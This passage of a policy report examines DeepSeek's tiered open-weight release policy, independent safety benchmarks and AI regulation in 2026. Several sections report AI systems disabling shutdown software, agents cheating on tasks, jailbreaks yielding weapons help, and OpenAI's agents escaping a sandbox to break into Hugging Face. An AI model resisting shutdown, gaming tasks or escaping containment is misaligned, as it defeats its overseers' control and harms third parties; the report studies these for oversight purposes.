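The result is less reliable as a forecast, because people keep finding better ways to train and use existing models, and the weights will still be available when they do. A developer could allow for this by releasing only models that fall well short of a threshold.

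Lagging developers could copy most of this test, because it mainly requires skill in training models. They would still need biologists to judge the answers and would have to use computing power to build a dangerous model they could never sell.

### What DeepSeek's policy requires

DeepSeek's policy is the most detailed attempt so far by a lagging open-weight developer to write its own rules. The 12-page summary the company published on 3 December 2026 covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. ChinaTechNews reports that a model approved for the website and API doesn't automatically qualify for release as downloadable weights.

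DeepSeek's evaluators must determine what a model can do, whether it is inclined to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 explains that the company distinguishes a model that can deceive people from one that also tends to. According to 程, DeepSeek records how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and how much the model adds to the risk, both on its own and combined with what already exists.

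The policy then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk area.

| Tier | The model's ability in that area | What DeepSeek requires before it releases the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without service-level filters, consideration of a phased release, and the ethics committee's approval |
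| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis showing a documented margin of safety, and the committee's approval |

In a *red-line analysis*, the company assesses how close the remaining risk comes to an outcome it has ruled out. If that risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek won't go ahead with the release as planned, but it can postpone it, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability. The table lists testing without filters under L2 because 程 does, but 刘 and TechNode report that it applies to every model DeepSeek plans to open.

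A chair and two vice-chairs lead DeepSeek's ethics committee, which may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek also requires its model testing teams to be independent of its release teams. This addresses the conflict between launch dates and safety work more directly than many American frameworks do.

Every release must come with a model card that summarises the test results, including those of any outside tests, and explains the release decision. This would be a large change in a country where SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only a few dozen of 857 releases.

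### What DeepSeek borrowed and what it adapted

The named risks, the tests tied to thresholds, and the review before release resemble those in American frameworks. The red lines come from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also uses "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory had already tried out this approach. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated an earlier assessment of the risks from advanced models in February, ten months before DeepSeek's policy. DeepSeek could therefore draw on a worked example from another Chinese organisation.

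DeepSeek adapted the practices that depend on hosting. It tests its models without the filters that users won't receive, and for L2 models it prefers safeguards that keep working after release. It still plans to protect unreleased weights from theft. These adaptations suggest that DeepSeek didn't merely copy a rival's document for appearances, because a company doing that would probably have promised to monitor users it can't see.

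One of DeepSeek's safeguards for open weights looks weak. 程 reports that licences and terms of use will cover each of the dangers, but DeepSeek releases most of its weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A ban on misuse would need separate terms, and someone building a weapon would ignore them.

DeepSeek may have tested its models for frontier risks before it adopted a public policy. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly done such evaluations by September 2025. If the report is right, DeepSeek resembles the British firms that had basic security controls but had never heard of Cyber Essentials, and the policy's main contribution might be the promise to publish results.

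### What outsiders cannot check

The policy relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. An outsider could learn that the committee found the margin sufficient without learning how wide it was. 程 considers measuring that margin one of the policy's real tests.

The choice of benchmarks can also decide the tier. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than DeepSeek's own report would suggest on some reasoning, software and cyber tests that the report did not include. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results. A company usually prefers tests that make its model look strong, but when it assigns a tier under this policy, it has a reason to prefer tests that make the model look weak. DeepSeek could remove much of the doubt by naming its tests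 and reference models in advance.

Comparison with rivals creates another difficulty, much like the one with relative-risk clauses. Suppose a DeepSeek model scores 70 on a test of hacking ability, while the strongest open-weight model scores 65 and the best closed model 85. The model is L2. If a rival then releases the weights of a model that scores 75, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 without having changed, and the company no longer has to do a red-line analysis or ask the committee. (Again, the scores are invented.)

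If every open-weight developer adopted DeepSeek's tiers, only developers whose models matched or passed the strongest open model would face the stricter rules. This is reasonable if the developer of the strongest model has checked it against a fixed limit, since weaker models should then fall below the limit too. It fails if that developer is careless, because every developer with a weaker model can treat the strongest one as the safe standard. DeepSeek's instruction to record the combined risk from all available models could expose this problem, depending on how much weight the committee gives that record.

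The stricter tiers may not affect DeepSeek itself at first. Concordia found that V4 Pro 0813 was less capable than the best open-weight models in every dangerous area it tested, so the model would probably have been rated L1 in all of them. But the model also resisted jailbreaks poorly, so Concordia warned that its lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk in use.

Testing without filters is also weaker than OpenAI's test, because the trained refusals remain unless DeepSeek retrains the model as an attacker would.

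Outsiders can at least test how the released models behave. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) describes 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group that took no money or special access from DeepSeek. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests. When warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. This is encouraging because ordinary users can add such an instruction. Fangcun and Concordia both found that the models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested, so their behaviour outside tests could be better or worse.

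### Other open-weight developers

DeepSeek's competitors have mostly adopted single practices instead of a whole framework. Moonshot changed its training data, and MiniMax restricted the public version of M4. Both practices suit open weights, and neither company needed an American rival's permission or help. How well MiniMax's approach works depends on how easily users can restore the missing capabilities, which the company would have to test by trying to restore them itself.

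Mistral and Alibaba Cloud had published no framework by June 2026. Alibaba opened the weights of a new model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, in the same week that DeepSeek published its policy. The model is fairly small, so releasing it without a framework is weak evidence of carelessness, but Alibaba will face DeepSeek's problem when it opens a much stronger one. The Future of Life Institute points out that Mistral, a French company, came last in its ranking although the European Union leads in AI safety regulation.

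OpenAI, by contrast, used the staff, tests and thresholds it had developed for hosted models when it released gpt-oss. A company can therefore be exemplary in both hosted and open-weight releases, and the better practices for open weights needn't come from companies that specialise in open models.

### Comparisons of models in December 2026

Three new comparisons appeared in the first three days of December. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a wider set of dangers. 凤凰网科技's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) reports the third, in which the ranking company Arena tested how open-weight models respond to dangerous requests when they can use tools.

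| | Artificial Analysis | Gray Swan | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Open and closed | Open and closed | 15 open-weight models |
| Method | Four public tests and one of its own, which uses common jailbreaks | 17 benchmarks with private questions | 735 dangerous requests from real users, with five attempts at each |
| Who is behind it | A benchmarking company, with Nvidia and Microsoft as partners on the list of risks | A security company whose co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 | A company that began as a Berkeley research project and sells evaluations to AI developers |

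Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services but runs open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers, to simulate what a motivated person would encounter. That is the right comparison for judging danger to the public, but it makes open-weight developers look less careful than they may be. Suppose two models have had identical training and each refuses 80% of harmful requests. If the hosted one also has a filter that blocks three-quarters of the rest, only 5% get through, compared with 20% for the open one.

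Filters explain less of the gap in Gray Swan's test of *reward hacking*, which measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios, including one in which an agent told to free up storage deleted a file that another team was using. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, which is also closed, cheated in 62.8%, so keeping the weights private evidently isn't enough to prevent cheating. Google's later Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, so a company can do much better with one model than with another.

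Gray Swan also measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon. Gemini 4 Neon helped in 5.7% of attempts for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, while GPT-6.2 Astra helped in 1.4% of attempts for chemical weapons. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models fared worst in a new tracker, apparently Gray Swan's. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them, but this also stops outsiders from checking them. It would be useful for other groups to repeat the tests, because Gray Swan has a link to OpenAI, whose models did so well.

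Arena's results are the most useful for judging diffusion, because all 15 models it tested have public weights. Arena chose requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations, and ran them in a sandbox with no internet connection. Other AI models judged whether the model had helped in each run. On average, the models carried out the request in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro carried out the request in 8.4% of runs, and MiniMax's M3.1 Flash in 44.2%.

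These models all have open weights, so open weights can't explain a twelvefold difference between them. MiniMax could presumably reduce its rate a good deal with training methods that its open-weight competitors already have. Its restrictions on M4 are a different practice for a different model, and the company has evidently not brought its other models up to the same standard.

Repeating a dangerous request made M3.1 Flash more likely to help. It helped in 44.2% of individual attempts, but it helped at least once in five attempts with 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had an independent 44.2% chance of getting help, the second figure would have been $1 - 0.558^5$, or about 95%, so the model must refuse some requests fairly consistently and agree to others nearly every time. A developer could find the requests it usually agrees to and train it to refuse them.

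Arena also found that the models helped with fraud more often (18.9% of runs) than with cyberattacks (11.6%). Models that began by using a tool carried out the request 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that began by replying in words. 凤凰网科技 adds that in 29.5% of cases a model refused only after taking some action, so a test that read only the final answer would have counted those cases as safe.

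These figures measure willingness, not the ability to do serious damage. Arena calls this edition a preview and plans to test closed models by the same method. Until it does, its ranking can't show whether closed models are safer.

### The case for openness

Supporters argue that open weights make models easier to examine. O'Brien, Qi and their colleagues needed control of a model's weights to learn which safeguards survive retraining, and a company that only sold access could have prevented such work. A published model also stays the same, so a second team can repeat a test exactly, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time.

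However, much useful scrutiny doesn't need open weights. Fangcun and Concordia tested DeepSeek's models through APIs. Concordia also tracks 15 developers, both open and closed. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* explains that it does this because companies' self-assessments lack common standards and independent checks. Closed developers could allow more of the deeper research by giving selected researchers access to the weights.

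Open models can also help defenders. A hospital or bank can run one on its own computers without sending private data to another company, and keep it running if a supplier raises prices or closes an account. Hugging Face used an open-weight model from Z.ai to contain the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers that attack and an open letter on the importance of open-weight models. The incident shows that the defensive benefit is real, but one case can't show that defenders gain more than attackers do. DeepSeek makes a similar argument and adds that open models reduce dependence on any single point of failure.

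If a handful of companies control every capable model, they can decide who may use AI and for what. The broadest argument for open weights is that they limit this power, though they may also create new dependence. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the spread of Chinese open-weight models to change which countries and companies people rely on, and doubt that every developer's business will last. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) treats the same developers' advanced models as a serious and growing threat to American national security.

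These benefits are strong reasons to publish the weights of most models, since most can't give anyone much help causing a catastrophe, but they are weaker reasons to publish a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Outside researchers might discover that danger within days of the release, but nobody could then recall the copies. A phased release keeps some of the benefits, because researchers and defenders can work with the model while the developer can still decide not to publish the weights.

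## Which developers laws and buyers reach, and what to expect of the rest

DeepSeek, like most developers with a safety framework, can weaken that framework at any time. By December 2026, governments had begun to make such promises legally binding, but mostly for the companies that had already made them.

| Rule | Who it covers | Main duties | Largest penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that use over $10^{26}$ operations to train a model, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it, summarise risk assessments, report serious incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
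| New York's RAISE Act | The same thresholds | Much the same, plus registration and a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models on the European market, with the strictest duties normally starting at $10^{25}$ operations | Assess and reduce severe risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
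| China's generative AI rules | Services for the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration for services that could sway public opinion | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws | In force since August 2023 |
| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Safety controls and audits | None | Signed in September 2026 |

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires large developers to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The duty to comply is the biggest change. When xAI released a model in 2025 that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, it risked only criticism. California's attorney general can now sue a developer that breaks its own framework. But developers still choose their own thresholds, so the law also gives them a reason to write vague ones.

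With each new frontier model, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers above the compute threshold but below $500 million in revenue only have to publish basic facts about a model and report serious incidents, and the law sets no fine if they don't.

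Legislators left most laggards out on purpose. The law's opening findings mention "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but add that these companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future and that the state may then need more legislation. Z.ai and MiniMax each reported less than $50 million in revenue for 2024 when preparing to list in Hong Kong, so their revenue would have had to grow more than tenfold for them to count as large.

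Both states also weakened their laws before finalizing them. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not require. A later Assembly analysis reports that California also cut the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York cut its penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01% of that revenue.

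New York also seems to have dropped the provision most likely to reach second-tier developers. Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the original act covered *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, if the developer spent more than $5 million on computing. The final definition is based on the amount of computing used in training, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley. A new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication.

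Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) also describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy, but lists which companies to cover among the questions California still has to settle. If the state gathers evidence only from the leading companies, it will learn little about those whose practices are least known to outsiders.

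### Enforcement so far

A serious test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off its models' safety filters to measure their hacking ability, and was running them on a system with no direct route to the internet. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the one service that fetched outside software and escaped through it.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone. Its rule on models that deceive their developers excludes deception in tests designed to provoke it. Legislators had narrowed some incident categories late in the process to cover only actual harm.

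California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation anyway and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He had also sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over Grok's sexualised images, and was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). New York's attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November and was still hiring for it (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

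States without a frontier AI law can use older laws. Alabama sent OpenAI a subpoena in August under its consumer-protection law. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* reports that the subpoena demanded the name of every employee who had ever raised a safety concern about a model test. Such a demand could discourage staff from raising concerns, since doing so may put their names in a government file.

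The state laws may not last. In December 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). A developer that doesn't expect these laws to last has less reason to build expensive procedures to comply with them.

### Europe, China and the White House accord

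The EU AI Act could reach more laggards than the American laws, because it applies to any company that offers a model in Europe, whatever its revenue. Its compute threshold is a tenth of California's, and the European Commission can also designate models below it, for example because they have many users. The act exempts developers of open-weight models from some of the paperwork, unless their models carry systemic risk, its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models.

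Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, Meta refused, and the first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that it does.

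Mistral got an F for safety frameworks, but as a signatory it may have a framework that outsiders haven't seen. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk have to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office, but they only have to publish a summary in some circumstances. The AI Office had been able to fine such companies for only four months, since August 2026.

Chinese regulators already have power over the country's lagging developers. A company can't legally open a chatbot to the public there until it has passed a security assessment and registered, and by March 2025 regulators had registered 346 services. The tests focus on matters such as political content, discrimination and privacy. If regulators added a test for biological risk, they could probably reach DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot faster than any foreign law could. But the rules cover services for the public in mainland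 China, so a company might still release model weights for download without the same checks.

The White House accord commits Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia to four layers of safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it sets no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

The next table applies these rules to the nine developers that the Future of Life Institute graded, listed from highest grade to lowest. California publishes no list of covered companies, so the entries in the California column are estimates.

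| Developer | Large developer under SB 53 | Signed the EU code in 2025 | Signed the White House accord | Chinese registration rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Google DeepMind | Probably | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Probably | No | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | Unlikely | No | No | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
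| xAI | Probably | Safety chapter only | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | Unclear | No | No | Yes |
| Mistral | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

Of the five companies with the lowest grades, xAI is the only one that signed the accord and the only one that SB 53 probably covers as a large developer.

### Leading models below the compute threshold

Legislators chose a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations to identify the most capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed on 4 December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with less than that, including some that had advanced the frontier. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an Anthropic employee later confirmed that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning, the stage after initial training in which a model learns from rewards. SB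 53 also counts that stage, so Anthropic's figure and the legal threshold appear to measure much the same thing.

Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer under SB 53, because training one model above the law's threshold is enough. According to a reply to the LessWrong post, Anthropic's largest models may well exceed that threshold. But SB 53 requires risk summaries only for frontier models, so Anthropic could legally release a model below the threshold without a summary, even if that model were among the best in the world.

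Second-tier developers are further from the threshold. A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters active at each step and $D$ is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, had 37 billion active parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of California's. DeepSeek's later models may have used much more, but if Anthropic can advance the frontier below $10^{26}$, a developer some months behind can do without that much as well.

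Kaplan added that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had usually been too high. Regulators who rely on such estimates could wrongly assume that a law covers a model, and would need the company's own records to be sure.

Other thresholds have drawbacks too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. Kaplan points out that this measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. A threshold based on dangerous abilities would fit the purpose best, but a developer would have to test the model to know whether it had crossed the threshold. SB 53 favours definitions that let a company know before training begins whether the law applies to it.

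California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027. It could propose keeping the compute threshold and also covering any model that matches an already covered one on a set of dangerous abilities. That would include capable second-tier models, but smaller companies would have to pay for tests that most of their models would pass easily.

### American companies that use Chinese models

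Customers could press lagging developers to improve their safety practices where the law doesn't, and American companies have become important users of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China investigated this use and found it widespread and hard to track. Companies chose the models for their low price, near-frontier performance and the freedom to customise them.

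Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 guest and host exchanges a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Neither company has a commercial agreement with a Chinese developer or has paid the developers anything.

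A customer that pays nothing has little influence over a developer. Airbnb can download Alibaba's model for free, so it has no contract to threaten to cancel if Alibaba doesn't publish a biological test. Airbnb could switch to another model, which might hurt Alibaba's reputation, but Alibaba might never learn why it switched. Free downloads therefore remove one of the main pressures that spread ISO certificates.

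The two committees' Republican chairmen want the government to use its buying power. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their proposals include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The chairmen compare these models with Huawei and ZTE equipment, which spread through American networks because it was cheap and later cost billions of dollars to remove.

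A ban based on nationality would do little to spread safety practices, because it would bar DeepSeek however good its safety framework was, while an American developer with no framework could still sell to the government. If federal contractors could use only open-weight models whose developers had published tests of dangerous capabilities, every developer that wanted this market would have a reason to run those tests.

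The chairmen could reply that their main concerns are espionage and dependence on a rival state. Their report warns that Chinese models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss, and no published test would rule this out. The government could exclude Chinese models from the most sensitive work for that reason and still require safety tests of every model it buys.

### Capabilities spread faster than safeguards

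Second-tier developers copy capabilities much faster than safety practices. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic, but Meta took 17 months and DeepSeek took 39.

Distillation helps explain why capabilities spread more readily than safety practices. The House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A developer can improve its model's problem-solving by training it on a rival's answers, but this doesn't give the developer a release committee or biologists like the rival's.

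Whether a company's safeguards are ready when its models become dangerous matters more than the age of its framework. If a laggard reaches a dangerous capability level $c$ months after the leader and adopts suitable safeguards $p$ months after the leader reached that level, its models go without those safeguards for $p - c$ months. Anthropic put its safeguards against biological misuse into use in May 2025, and DeepSeek published its policy 19 months later. The gap is 12 months if the capability lag is seven months, 15 if it is four, and five if it is 14.

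This estimate could be wrong in either direction. Anthropic acted as a precaution, without proof that its model was dangerous, and a lag in general ability may differ from a lag in biology. V4 Pro's modest results in Concordia AI's tests suggest that DeepSeek may not yet have needed such safeguards. But the 19 months run only until a policy is published, and DeepSeek's staff may take longer to put it into practice.

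### Whether to reduce the leaders' risk or the laggards'

Suppose three leading developers each have a 0.5% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and two laggards each have a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is

$$1 - 0.995^3 \times 0.95^2 \approx 11.1\%$$

The figures are invented, but they show how much depends on which companies improve.

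| Change | Chance of at least one accident in a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.1% |
| Leaders halve their risk | 10.4% |
| Leaders eliminate their risk | 9.8% |
| Laggards halve their risk | 6.4% |
| Laggards become as safe as the leaders | 2.5% |

Halving the risk at the two laggards would do more good than eliminating it at all three leaders. It might also cost less, since the laggards can copy existing practices while the leaders would have to invent new ones.

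The strongest objection is that the most dangerous capabilities appear first at the leaders. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased OpenAI model that was more capable than any the company had released. An accident with such a model could do far more damage than one with a second-tier developer's model. In the example, the laggards cause about 6.7 times as many accidents as the leaders. If each accident at a leader did more than 6.7 times as much harm as one at a laggard, halving the leaders' risk would prevent more harm than halving the laggards' risk.

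Nobody knows the true ratio. It could easily be higher than 6.7 for loss of control over the most advanced systems, in which case the leaders' own safety would matter most. It should be close to one for misuse of a capability that both groups have, or below one if the laggards' weights are public, because nobody can withdraw them. The case for spreading practices to laggards is therefore stronger for biological and cyber misuse than for the dangers of AI that improves itself.

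A lag also gives defenders time. If a leader finds that its model can detect a new kind of software flaw and restricts that ability, other companies have some months to repair their systems before an open-weight model can do the same. Nearly all popular sites had installed the fix for Heartbleed within two months, so a seven-month lag would protect most large websites. It would help much less with devices that nobody updates, or with a new pathogen, because testing and manufacturing a vaccine usually takes longer.

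The example also assumes that the companies' risks are independent, which is least realistic for deliberate misuse. Someone whom Anthropic's filters block may try a laggard's model instead. Improvements at the leaders then shift some of the danger to the laggards rather than remove it, so the laggards' safeguards matter more than the table suggests.

### Five predictions for the end of 2027

The following predictions about AI developers are based on evidence from other industries. They run to 31 December 2027, and the probabilities are rough judgements.

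Published safety frameworks will probably spread before outside audits do. Six of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's index had published a framework by early December 2026. At the end of 2027, the number with a published framework should exceed the number with a published verdict from an outside auditor on whether they follow it by at least four (80% confidence). Publishing a framework costs little and the laws in force require it, whereas an audit can embarrass the company that pays for it. Two plans could prove this prediction wrong. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to give outside evaluators about as much access as Anthropic's internal risk teams have, and StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports on a proposal to require audits by state-licensed auditors.

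Adoption will cluster around legal deadlines, as it did around the Paris summit (65%). New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and on 2 August that year the EU AI Act's duties extend to general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025. The prediction is wrong if fewer than half of the new and revised frameworks that the nine companies publish from 5 December 2026 onwards appear within 30 days of either date. Those periods cover about 30% of the days, so a share near 30% would suggest that the deadlines made no difference.

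There is an 80% chance that at least one of Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai will publish a full framework. Now that DeepSeek has a policy, these companies have a close competitor to imitate, and they can hire the same Chinese safety specialists. A framework required by Chinese law would not be evidence of imitation. If none of the four has published one by the end of 2027, DeepSeek's example will look much less influential than it does now.

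Practices that protect the developer will spread faster than those that protect other people (65%). If SaferAI scores the same twelve companies again on the same criteria, the median score for security against theft should rise by more percentage points than the median for safeguards against misuse. The Gordon-Loeb model predicts this because a company bears most of the loss when someone steals its weights. An equal or larger rise for misuse safeguards would count against this prediction, and might mean that lawsuits or regulators had begun to make developers pay for harm to others.

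Finally, at least one of the nine developers will publicly justify a release or a weaker safeguard by pointing to a rival's already available model (85%). OpenAI's framework permits this if the company announces it, and DeepSeek's tiers depend on such comparisons. The prediction fails if no developer gives that reason in a model card, framework or official statement. A year without such a justification would suggest that relative-risk clauses are less likely to lower standards across the industry than their critics fear.
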